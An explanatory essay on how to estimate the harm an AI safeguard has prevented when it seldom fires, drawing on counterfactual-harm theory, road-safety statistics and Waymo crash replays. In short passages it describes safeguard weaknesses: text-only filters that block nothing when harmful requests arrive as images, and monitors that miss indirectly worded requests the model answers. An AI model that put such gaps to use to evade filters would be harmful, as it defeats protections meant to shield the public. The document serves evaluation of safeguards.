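# Estimating the harm an AI safeguard has prevented when it rarely fires

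## What prevented harm means and why firings do not measure it

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code) use several kinds at once. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request because its developers trained it to, for example when a user asks how to build a bomb from household materials. A filter is a separate classifier that blocks requests or answers, such as one that checks every exchange for help with chemical or biological weapons. A monitor reviews what a model or a user does and flags cases for action. It might read a coding agent's log and flag a command that would delete a customer's database. An intervention is the action that follows a flag, such as stopping the agent, banning an account,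 or giving a suicidal user the number of a crisis line.

A firing is any occasion when a safeguard acts, and firings are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons filter built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers ran it in shadow mode, where it recorded its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. The newer filter also held up better against people Anthropic had invited to break it. Firings fell more than sevenfold while protection improved, which suggests that the number of firings is a poor measure of protection.

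It is tempting to measure prevented harm by counting firings because there is little else to go on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited, and adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. But every company has a count of firings in its logs.

### Two worlds, one of them observed

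Prevented harm is the expected harm without the safeguard minus the expected harm with it, allowing everything else in the world to respond in each case. For example, if a chatbot refuses a thousand people and they turn to a search engine instead, any harm that results counts toward the harm with the safeguard. Nobody observes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the safeguard.

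Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this kind of comparison into mathematics. They start from a common account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Their definition, written for outcomes that one can list, is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action somebody took, ā is the default action to compare it with, x is the circumstances, y is the outcome that followed, and U is how well off the person ends up. The sum runs over every outcome y′ that could have followed the default, weights each by its probability given what actually happened, and counts only those that would have left the person better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two U terms swapped. A short theorem shows that the action's expected utility minus the default's equals expected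 benefit minus expected harm.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so survival statistics can't be used to distinguish them. But the first treatment kills no one, while the second kills 10% of all patients who would have lived untreated, since half of the 20% it kills would have recovered anyway. In the terms of the theorem, the first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of zero, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

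For a safeguard, the action is turning it on and the default is leaving it off. Prevented harm is then the net figure, the harm the safeguard averts minus any harm it causes, for instance by blocking a parent who asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. A good experiment can estimate the net figure, but separating the harm averted from the harm caused requires a causal model of what each person would have done otherwise.

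Evans (2004) argues in *Airbag benefits, airbag costs* that the data show the difference between the number of drivers air bags save and the number they kill, but not the size of either group. The paper takes air bags to cut the risk of death by about 10%, so if 100 drivers die in a set of crashes without bags, 90 would die in the same crashes with them. Those 90 are not necessarily among the original 100, because some drivers live because of the bag and others die because of it. By the end of 2002, US regulators had confirmed 230 deaths, mostly of children, from bags that went off in crashes that were otherwise not life-threatening.

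The answer also depends on the default chosen for comparison. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the natural default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a careless doctor. For a filter, the default could be no filter or last year's filter. These can give very different totals, so a figure for prevented harm means little unless its publisher names the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that adds a default level of well-being. In simple cases, it treats an action as harmful only if the person ends up below that level and another action would have led to a better outcome. This definition seems better suited to judging a single act than to adding up effects over millions of requests, and Richens and colleagues object that it becomes unworkable outside simple models.

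We can still infer something about the outcomes we don't observe. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines software that narrows an expert's choice to a short list, and shows that under certain assumptions ordinary records can at least bound the average harm.

### What a firing can hide

Most of a filter's firings can be false alarms even when the filter is quite accurate by ordinary standards, because harmful requests are scarce. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches every harmful request and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will fire about 11,000 times in a million requests. Roughly ten of every eleven firings will be mistakes.

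A firing can also be correct and still prevent nothing, if the danger would have passed anyway. Implanted defibrillators, which shock a heart out of a dangerous rhythm, provide good evidence of this. *Are implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks a surrogate for sudden cardiac death* (2006) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 458 patients to ordinary treatment with or without a defibrillator. The devices delivered 70 shocks that reviewers judged appropriate. Fifteen patients without a device died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three patients with one. The groups were equal in size, so the devices prevented about 12 such events, and counting each shock as a prevented event would have overstated their effect nearly sixfold. That ratio is uncertain because 12 is a small number. The researchers suggest that shocks outnumbered prevented events because many of these rhythms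 stop by themselves.

The gap is far wider for air bags. Evans estimates that about 1.7 million went off in the United States in 2003. *Table 2-30*, an official US table of lives saved by restraints, credits air bags with 1,816 lives in the latest year it covers, which is on the order of one life per thousand firings. A quarter of the bags that fired in fatal crashes in 2002 did so in crashes that were not even roughly frontal, the kind the bags are meant for. The count of firings also leaves out the times a bag failed to fire. In at least 15% of the head-on crashes that killed a driver who had an air bag, the bag never went off.

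Counting firings can also understate the harm prevented. A single ban may end a long series of attempts, yet the log records one firing. A safeguard that never fires may be useless, redundant or extremely effective, and its log is empty in all three cases. A useless safeguard does not fire because it fails to detect harmful requests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave two text-only filters 100 harmful requests as plain text, and the filters blocked 100 and 81 of them. When the same words arrived as pictures, both filters blocked none, because no part of the picture reached them. A redundant safeguard does not fire because another measure stops the same requests first. A strong deterrent does not fire because people who know about it do not try.

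### From a firing to an amount of harm

For a filter, the average harm that one firing prevents is a product of five terms:

prevented harm per firing = P(harmful) × P(model complies) × P(person acts) × P(act succeeds) × severity

The expected harm a filter prevents by stopping a request is the chance that the request was harmful, that the model would have complied with it, that the person would have acted on the answer, and that the act would have succeeded, multiplied by the damage it would then have done. Each term is conditional on the ones before it. The formula assumes that anyone the filter stops gives up. In practice some will reach the same harmful end by another route, which is called substitution, so the later terms should count only the model's uplift, meaning how much more the person can achieve with the AI system than with other available means.

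In an invented example, two filters each fire 50 times in a million requests. Filter A responds to blunt wording, and Filter B responds to indirect wording.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Firings per million requests | 50 | 50 |
| Request was harmful | 90% | 50% |
| Model would have complied | 2% | 60% |
| Person would have acted | 2% | 2% |
| Act would have succeeded | 10% | 10% |
| Severity of a success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
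| Prevented harm per firing | $18 | $300 |
| Prevented harm per million requests | $900 | $15,000 |

Filter A prevents about one-seventeenth as much harm as Filter B, because the model would have refused nearly all of the requests Filter A catches anyway. Filter A still looks like the better product because nine in ten of its firings are genuine. If Filter A covered a subject where a success does $50 million of damage, it would prevent $90,000 of harm, about six times as much as Filter B, and both logs would stay the same.

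The gap between 2% and 60% is more realistic than it may look. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions and put each version to an open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, eight times. (Most of the "monitors" of the title are filters in the sense used above.) The model answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once, and 340 of the indirect ones. The filters, by contrast, flagged more requests as the wording got blunter. On the indirect versions, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 26% of the requests the model refused and 4% of those it answered. Of those roughly 93 catches, about 14 (15%) were requests the model answered at least once, compared with 53% of all the indirect requests. An analyst who multiplied that filter's firings by the model's average compliance would therefore overstate the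 second term more than threefold. For the best filter in the test, the share was about half, much closer to the average. The error depends on the filter, so it has to be measured on the requests that filter flags.

### Which terms a company can see

Compliance is the term a company can measure best, because it can send the flagged requests to the same model with the filter switched off and check which ones the model answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) does a version of this with test prompts. The model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%) without the filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. Refusals of 250 safe prompts also rose from 3 to 27 with the filter, though one of the original three was a good answer that a keyword detector had misread as a refusal. The larger caveat is that the 73.2% comes from two published collections of prompts, and a company's users may send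 quite different requests.

Reviewers can only partly tell whether a request was harmful. They can read the words and sometimes the rest of the conversation, but a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question. The company hardly ever learns whether the person would have acted or whether the act would have succeeded, since such acts take place in homes, laboratories and other companies' networks. At best, it can estimate severity from records of similar crimes or accidents. The evidence is somewhat better for a monitor that watches an AI agent, because the agent's command is itself the act and appears in the log.

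Vehicle safety researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Glassbrenner (2003), in *Estimating the Lives Saved by Safety Belts and Air Bags*, explains that the US road safety agency infers how many people a device saved rather than counting them crash by crash. It uses the number of deaths that did occur and the device's effectiveness, the fraction of harmful outcomes that a safeguard prevents among those it covers. To estimate effectiveness, researchers would like to know exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or requests made. They often lack this figure, so they use other methods. Quasi-induced exposure treats crashes that the device cannot affect as a proxy for exposure. Double-pair comparison uses death ratios between two occupants of the same car, with and without the device.

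### Five views and four questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about how anyone could come to know the harm that a safeguard has prevented. There are five main views:

- Compare outcomes with and without the safeguard across many cases, and take the difference as the estimate.
- Use reconstruction: rebuild a single event in detail and replay it with the safeguard added or removed.
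- Run a holdout, a randomly chosen share of cases in which the safeguard is deliberately switched off, and watch what happens there.
- Model the whole path from request to injury, estimate each step from the best evidence available, and multiply.
- Do not make prevented harm the headline number, and report quantities that a company can actually measure.

They differ on four questions. The first is whether the records contain the cases where the safeguard worked. The second is whether another safeguard would have stopped the harm anyway, leaving this one with a small marginal contribution (the harm it stops that the others would have let through). The third is what people do after a safeguard stops them, and what they decide before they try. The fourth is how much anyone can learn when harmful events are few or absent.

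## The first view: compare outcomes with and without the safeguard

People who hold the first view think we can estimate the effect of a seat belt even though nobody can watch the same crash both with and without one. If many people crash with belts and many without, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their death rates is the effect of the belt. In practice the groups are never quite alike, so most of the skill is in choosing whom to compare.

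Three American organizations have developed this approach extensively. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal road safety agency. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research group funded by insurers. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from NHTSA and competing carmakers.

A good reason to compare outcomes on the road is that laboratory tests can mislead. *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (1991), a chapter of Evans's book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, explains why. A belt that works at all will save nearly everyone in crashes only just severe enough to kill an unbelted driver, but it will save no one if the crash is severe enough. Its effect on the road therefore depends on how many crashes of each severity people have. Engineers tend to test a device at the severity they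 designed it for, and Evans suggests that this helps explain why devices had often done worse on the road than in tests. He cites a review of 101 deaths of front-seat occupants, in which reviewers judged about half the deaths unpreventable with the restraints then available.

Field data also include any harm a device causes, such as deaths from air bags, so the comparison gives the device's net effect. Researchers don't have to leave anyone unprotected on purpose, because many people have already driven without the device.

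### Why the obvious comparison fails

Evans's definition of effectiveness requires that nothing changes except the use of the device. Comparing belt use among drivers who died with belt use among all drivers doesn't meet this requirement, because belted drivers are more careful and so have fewer and milder crashes. The comparison therefore counts the benefit of their care as an effect of the belt. Evans quotes two earlier researchers who said that "nearly everything" else differs between people who wear belts and people who don't. Some published estimates made this way are as high as 90%, and Evans considers them grossly wrong.

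Matching crashes by severity helps, but probably not enough. A study of North Carolina police reports compared belted and unbelted drivers in crashes of similar severity and estimated that belts were 65% effective. Evans's method gives 42% for drivers, and he takes the gap as a sign of large biases in the higher figure.

### Two people in the same crash

Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, used a second person in the same car as a yardstick. A driver and a front passenger go through the same crash, in the same car, at the same speed. The method, double-pair comparison, has three steps:

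1. Take the fatal crashes in which the driver wore a belt and the front passenger did not. Divide the number of drivers killed by the number of passengers killed.
2. Do the same for the fatal crashes in which neither wore a belt.
3. Divide the first ratio by the second. The result, R, is the belted driver's risk of death as a fraction of the unbelted driver's. Effectiveness is 1 − R.

Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, works through the method with US records from 1977 to 1985:

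| | Drivers killed | Front passengers killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver belted, passenger unbelted | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
| Neither belted | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |

When neither wears a belt, drivers and front passengers die about equally often, with 0.983 driver deaths per passenger death. When only the driver wears one, the ratio falls to 0.489, or about one driver death for every two passenger deaths. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives R = 0.497, so belts cut the driver's risk of death by 50.3%.

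The method needs no count of survivors, which is useful because the richest source of data, a US census of fatal crashes, leaves out every crash that killed nobody. Suppose there were N crashes of the first kind. The number of drivers killed is N times the belted driver's risk, and the number of passengers killed is N times the unbelted passenger's risk. Dividing one by the other cancels N. The number of crashes cancels in the same way in the second group. Dividing the first ratio by the second then cancels the unbelted passenger's risk, leaving only the ratio of the two drivers' risks. If belted drivers have milder crashes, their passengers' risk falls too. The difference in severity also cancels, as long as it lowers the driver's and passenger's risks by about the same factor.

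The passenger serves only as a comparison for the driver, so the estimate should not depend on whether the passenger wore a belt, provided the analyst keeps belted and unbelted passengers apart. Kahane checks this by repeating the calculation with belted passengers. In that group, 739 drivers and 895 passengers died when the driver also wore a belt, and 374 drivers and 226 passengers died when the driver did not. These counts give an effectiveness of 50.1%, almost identical to the earlier estimate.

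Evans split people into three age groups and used passengers in every seat for comparison. This produced 46 estimates from crashes between 1975 and 1983, with a weighted average of 41% and a standard error of 4 points. NHTSA had reviewed other evidence and settled on a range of 40% to 50%. Evans combined the two and got 43%, with a standard error of 3 points, so the 43% comes only partly from double-pair comparison.

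His estimates drew on more than 30,000 deaths of unbelted people but only about 1,400 deaths of belted ones. Kahane's figure for drivers is about eight percentage points higher than Evans's, although their records largely overlap, so the estimate clearly depends on which years and people are included. Chance also affects the estimate. For front-seat occupants as a group, the method gives 28% in 1978 and 53% in 1982. NHTSA uses 45% for cars and 60% for pickups, vans and SUVs.

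Most drivers who die are alone in the front, and double-pair comparison has to leave them out. Evans looked at two ways this could distort the result. In a crash from the right, a passenger's body can cushion an unbelted driver, which makes belts look slightly less useful than they are for people driving alone, a bias he puts at less than 1%. Lone drivers also have more frontal crashes and fewer rollovers, but allowing for that left the estimate almost unchanged. He worried more about false reports of belt use, and he ended his data at 1983 because survivors had more reason to lie once states began to pass belt laws.

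### Crashes that the device cannot affect

Double-pair comparison suits a device that protects one person in a car and not another. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something, protects everyone in the car or no one. It can also prevent the crash, leaving nothing to record.

For devices like this, researchers use quasi-induced exposure, with crashes that the device cannot affect as the proxy for time in traffic. For automatic braking, the usual choice is being hit from behind, since a car's own brakes can't stop the car behind it. Here is an invented example:

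| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Cars without it | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

The ratio for equipped cars is half the ratio for unequipped cars, so automatic braking cuts these crashes by 50%. If the equipped cars had driven twice as far, they would have hit 200 cars and been hit 400 times, and the estimate would still be 50%. But both groups would then have hit 200 cars, so the device would seem useless if we compared only those counts.

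PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applies this method to equipment records that nine carmakers supplied for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The MITRE Corporation, the nonprofit that runs PARTS, matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police reports from 16 states. It found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes, about 2.1 million of them in the types of crash relevant to the features under study. The analysts used logistic regression, which estimates the same ratio of ratios as the table above while adjusting for the driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit, type of vehicle and other differences. The control for every feature was crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind.

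| Feature | Crashes counted | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | All front-to-rear | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| | Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| | Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian automatic braking | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| | Serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |
| Lane departure warning alone | All single-vehicle road departures | 2% | −0.5% to 4.7% |

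The two kinds of braking show why field data are useful. The technologies are closely related, and it would be hard to guess from their descriptions that one cuts its target crashes by half and the other by less than a tenth.

If automatic braking turns a crash that would have broken someone's leg into one that only dents a bumper, the crash drops out of the injury count. The 55.3% therefore includes both crashes that the brakes prevented and crashes that they made less severe. The effect is smaller for serious injuries and deaths, perhaps because more of those crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. PARTS tried to estimate the effect on deaths alone but had too few cases for a stable result, so we can't treat the 41.8% as the share of deaths prevented.

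The control could also be biased, because a car that brakes hard by itself might get hit from behind more often, which would make automatic braking look better than it is. Some evidence against this comes from mileage data, which lets researchers compare crashes per mile directly, much as Waymo does for its driverless cars and human drivers. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that a PARTS study using mileage found a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 48% from crash-based methods. If extra rear impacts were inflating the crash-based figure, it should be the higher of the two. The control is less reliable for the lane systems, because cars tend to run off the road on fast rural roads and to get hit from behind elsewhere.

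### When the unprotected group runs out

About half of the 2019 models in the crash data lacked automatic braking, but so many newer cars have it that few unequipped ones remain for comparison. PARTS could compare equipped 2023 models with unequipped 2019 models, but newer cars tend to have fewer crashes for other reasons too, and the comparison would count all of that reduction as an effect of automatic braking.

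PARTS therefore looked at unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019 and measured how their odds of a relevant crash, compared with a control crash, changed from one model year to the next. It assumed the same trend continued after 2019 and subtracted it from the results for newer cars. Suppose the log odds for equipped 2023 cars are 0.80 lower than for unequipped 2019 cars, an apparent 55% reduction in the odds. If unequipped cars were already improving by 0.02 a year, four years of that trend accounts for 0.08 of the difference. The remaining 0.72 is a 51% reduction.

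The study finds that the effectiveness of automatic braking rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. The second figure depends heavily on the assumed trend and is difficult to check because hardly any new cars now lack automatic braking.

The PARTS data also record only whether the factory fitted a system, not whether the driver had switched it off. Evans distinguishes between a device's effectiveness when people use it and its field effectiveness, which allows for people who don't. The PARTS figures measure field effectiveness. If drivers kept automatic braking on for 80% of their exposure to these crashes, a field effectiveness of 49.1% would imply about 61% when the system was on. The 49.1% figure is the right one for estimating how many crashes the equipment has prevented, and the 61% figure is the right one for judging how well it works when on. PARTS thinks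 disuse matters most for lane-keeping systems, since earlier research found that drivers use them less than other features.

### From a percentage to a number of lives

Suppose N people would have died without a device that has effectiveness e. With the device, N × (1 − e) of them die. Call that number D, since it is the one that appears in the records. Then N is D / (1 − e), and the number of lives saved is the difference between N and D:

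lives saved = D × e / (1 − e)

If 10,000 people die while wearing seat belts, and belts prevent 45% of the deaths that would otherwise occur, about 18,180 people would have died without them, so the belts saved about 8,180 lives.

This estimate is based entirely on deaths. D counts people who died despite wearing a belt, and e comes from comparing deaths. Air bags that fire in harmless crashes add nothing to the estimated number of lives saved, however often they fire.

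The result depends heavily on e, especially for very effective devices. With the same 10,000 deaths, an effectiveness of 41% implies about 6,950 lives saved, and 50% implies 10,000. At 90% the formula gives 90,000, and at 95% it gives 190,000, so a small error in e can double the answer.

### Adding up many devices

A modern car has many safety devices, and adding up separate estimates for each would count some people twice. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), deals with this by applying the devices one after another. His example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology and no belts:

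| Device added | Effectiveness | Deaths remaining | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point belt | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

Together the devices save 619 people. Applying each percentage to the original 1,000 would give 794, because that counts some drivers as saved by both the belt and the air bag. In practice Kahane works backwards. He starts with the deaths that occurred in modern cars, like the 381 in this example, and removes the newest device first, then the next newest, until he gets back to a 1960 car.

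The order changes each device's share but not the total of 619. If the percentages stay the same and belts come before steering columns, belts get credit for 420 lives instead of 369, and steering columns for 70 instead of 121. The model therefore supports a claim about all the devices together better than a claim about any one of them.

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The yearly figure grew from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012, when seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the lives saved. That year 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks, and by his model 49,214 would have died in vehicles with 1960 technology and no belts. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019.

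These totals rest on the assumption that safety equipment doesn't change how people drive. Evans's 43% is the fall in deaths if unbelted people were to buckle up "but not otherwise change their behavior". Kahane's model likewise assumes that people in cars with no belts or air bags would have driven as far and as fast as they did. A full account of prevented harm would include how they might respond to the missing protection, for example by driving more cautiously.

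The IIHS estimate concerns a programme of crash tests. The institute began rating new cars in 1995 to push carmakers beyond what the law required. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, ask how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles with a good rating had stayed at its starting level. Their formula extends the simpler one:

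lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

F is the number of deaths in a year, E is the effectiveness of a good rating compared with a lower one, G is the share of vehicles rated good that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. For example, if 1,000 people die, a good rating is 40% effective, and the share of vehicles rated good has risen from 20% to 80%, the improvement has saved about 353 people. If the share rises from zero to 100%, the formula becomes the simpler one given earlier.

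Schumacher and colleagues estimate that 48,352 lives were saved from 1999 to 2024. Other versions of the calculation, which did not separate belted from unbelted people, gave between 50,349 and 55,149. That range probably understates the uncertainty, because every version estimates E by comparing deaths per registered vehicle, mostly without adjusting for the age and sex of drivers or the weight of vehicles. Reassuringly, earlier studies that did adjust for such factors found broadly similar effects. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the ratings caused, because the government was running its own crash tests and tightening its standards over the same period. IIHS is also assessing its own programme.

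### What an AI company would need

To estimate prevented harm this way, an AI company would need a group without the safeguard, a class of events the safeguard cannot affect, and a count of the harms that got through.

Road safety researchers didn't have to create an unprotected group, because some people didn't wear belts and new devices took years to spread. An AI company can switch on a filter for all its users at once. It can then compare them with last month's users, or with people who use an older model, a rival's product, or an open-weight model they run themselves, but none of these groups is a good match. People who seek out an unfiltered model probably want different things from it, much as unbelted drivers differ from belted ones. Last month's users are mostly the same people, but the company may have changed the model when it added the filter. PARTS has a similar problem with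 newer cars, and projecting an old trend forward seems riskier for AI, which changes far more in a year than cars do.

A gradual launch would give a better comparison, especially if the order in which customers got the filter had little to do with how risky they were. A period in shadow mode, like Anthropic's trial of its weapons filter, would also help, because the filter takes no action during that period and the outcomes are those that occur without its protection.

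A company could probably find suitable control events in its own logs. For a weapons filter, it might use another kind of misuse that the filter ignores, such as attempts to write scam emails. If weapons incidents fell relative to scam attempts after the filter was introduced, that would be evidence that it worked. The total number of requests would be a poor control. If a million students joined to get help with homework, weapons incidents per request would fall without any change in the number of dangerous users. The safeguard also must not affect the control events. If the company bans people whom the weapons filter flags, and some of them are also scammers, scam attempts will fall too, and the filter will look less effective than it is.

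Counting the harms is the hardest part. When a crash kills someone in the United States, the death is recorded in a national census, and researchers can use the vehicle's identification number to look up its equipment. No general system connects a poisoning or a fraud to the AI conversation that may have contributed to it. A company may hear about some cases from the police, a lawsuit or a newspaper, but these are a haphazard sample. For the rarest harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, D may be zero, and then the formula gives zero lives saved for any effectiveness below 100%.

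This comparison is more promising for a monitor that watches AI agents, because the log records what the agent did and customers usually notice the damage. A company could count the damaging actions that agents completed for customers with the monitor and for similar customers without it. As a control, it could compare how often the two groups had a kind of mistake that the monitor isn't built to catch, such as code that fails its tests. The prospects for crisis interventions are somewhere in between. Official records include suicides but don't routinely show whether the person had been talking to a chatbot, and the company that has the conversation may never learn that the user died.

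Even where all three ingredients exist, a single company may have too few cases. Carmakers had the same problem, so they send their records to MITRE, which returns only aggregated and anonymised results. PARTS also requires at least three carmakers in each vehicle category, so that nobody can pick out one company's figures. AI companies could copy that arrangement for incidents involving agents. For harms that happen away from the computer, they would first need an equivalent of the vehicle identification number.

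## The second view: rebuild each event and replay it without the safeguard

An investigator rebuilds one event in enough detail to run it again, then replays it with only the safeguard removed. The difference between the two outcomes is the harm the safeguard prevented in that event. Each event is compared with its own replay, so the method doesn't need a separate group of unprotected people, who might differ from the protected group in other ways.

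This approach is especially attractive for rare harms. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published some of the most detailed work of this kind. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles of driving to show statistically that driverless cars prevent deaths. Waymo's researchers instead reconstructed past fatal crashes and simulated how a Waymo car would have done in each one.

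### Putting a driverless car into 72 fatal crashes

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo was already running driverless taxis in the area. Public agencies supplied usable records for 92 of the crashes, but at one site the road had changed too much to simulate. An outside engineering firm rebuilt the remaining 91 from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, data from recorders in the cars. Its engineers didn't know that Waymo was behind the study or what it was for, so they had no reason to make the crashes easy to avoid.

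Waymo then replaced one human driver at a time with its own software. It left out motorcyclists, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers, along with roads its taxis could not use, such as those with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes. Fifty-two were initiators, who made the first surprising move, such as running a red light. The other 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

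Timing was the hardest part. Suppose the original driver was going 20 miles per hour over the limit when another car pulled out. Waymo's software doesn't speed, so a Waymo car that started from the same place would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore shifted the starting point so that the two cars would still collide if neither reacted. They started the Waymo car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other car, then let the software drive. The other car kept to its course and never braked or swerved, even if its driver had done so in the real crash. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

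| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash milder | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged cases, another car hit the responder from behind. In the four milder ones, someone turned left across the Waymo car's path with little warning. In one of these, the responder's speed at impact fell from 51 to 29 miles per hour, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29% to 12%.

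The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because most of these crashes began when somebody ran a light, drifted out of a lane or turned without enough of a gap, which Waymo designs its software not to do. That also probably makes the result robust, since it doesn't depend on split-second timing. But the result covers only crashes that humans started, and driverless cars may start other kinds. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating their results as a full estimate of the effect on safety.

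The responder results depend much more on the details. The simulated car avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without any urgent braking or swerving. The human drivers may have failed to do the same because they were distracted, but the reconstructions may also be wrong. Police reports rarely describe the surrounding traffic, so a reconstruction could leave out a van in the next lane that blocked the driver's view. Some of the avoided crashes were near misses in the simulation, so a small error in a car's speed or position could have changed the outcome.

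### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so those drivers make a poor standard of comparison. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) added a reference model, a simulated driver who represents a chosen standard of human performance. Their simulated driver is sober and always watching the danger. The researchers say no such driver exists in the human population.

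The model's reaction time depends on how quickly evidence of a problem builds up. Waymo fitted it to records of ordinary people driving, including crashes and near-crashes. Once it reacts, the model can brake hard, or brake and swerve, about as sharply as people do in real emergencies.

Waymo tested the model on 16 of the 39 responder cases. It left out the three in which another car struck from behind and the 20 that its own car had avoided without an emergency manoeuvre.

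| | Original drivers | Attentive driver model | Waymo software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 16 conflicts | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Serious injury risk remaining | 100% | 16% | 7% |

The software prevented 12 crashes compared with the original drivers and two compared with an attentive driver. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they use different defaults.

The comparison covers only the last few seconds before a crash. Until the conflict begins, the reference model drives as the Waymo car does, so it benefits from Waymo's choice of speed. The study can't show how an attentive person would have done if they had also driven the approach.

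### Removing the safety driver

In the Chandler studies, Waymo added a safeguard to events that had happened without one. An AI company usually has the opposite problem, because its safeguard has fired and it wants to know what would have happened without it. Waymo had the same problem when it tested its cars with a trained driver at the wheel who could take over at any time. If the driver took over and there was no crash, the takeover might have prevented one or might have been unnecessary.

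In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues simulated what the car would have done each time the safety driver took over, had the driver not intervened. Their data cover 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019 with a safety driver, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. For each takeover, they gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from that moment and let it continue. They then checked whether the simulated car's path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

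An overlap doesn't necessarily mean there would have been a crash. In one of the paper's examples, the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind runs into it. The vehicle behind kept its speed in the recording only because the car in front did too. When the researchers found an overlap like this, they replaced the other driver's recorded behaviour with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.

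In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation found that the car would have touched nothing if the driver had not taken over. In 27 cases it would have touched something, and in two more the takeover made a real collision milder. These figures imply more than 27,000 takeovers in all, most of which had nothing to do with safety.

The replays also show which kinds of crash the safety drivers prevented. There were 47 contacts in total, 18 real and 29 simulated. Of the 15 collisions between cars on crossing or turning paths, 14 happened only in the simulation, but 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions really happened, and in nearly all of them someone ran into the back of the Waymo. A safety driver can brake for a car that ignores a stop sign, but can do much less about one coming from behind.

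Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and one of their most serious cases shows why. A car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stops and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve. If that driver would have swerved in time, there was no collision for the takeover to prevent.

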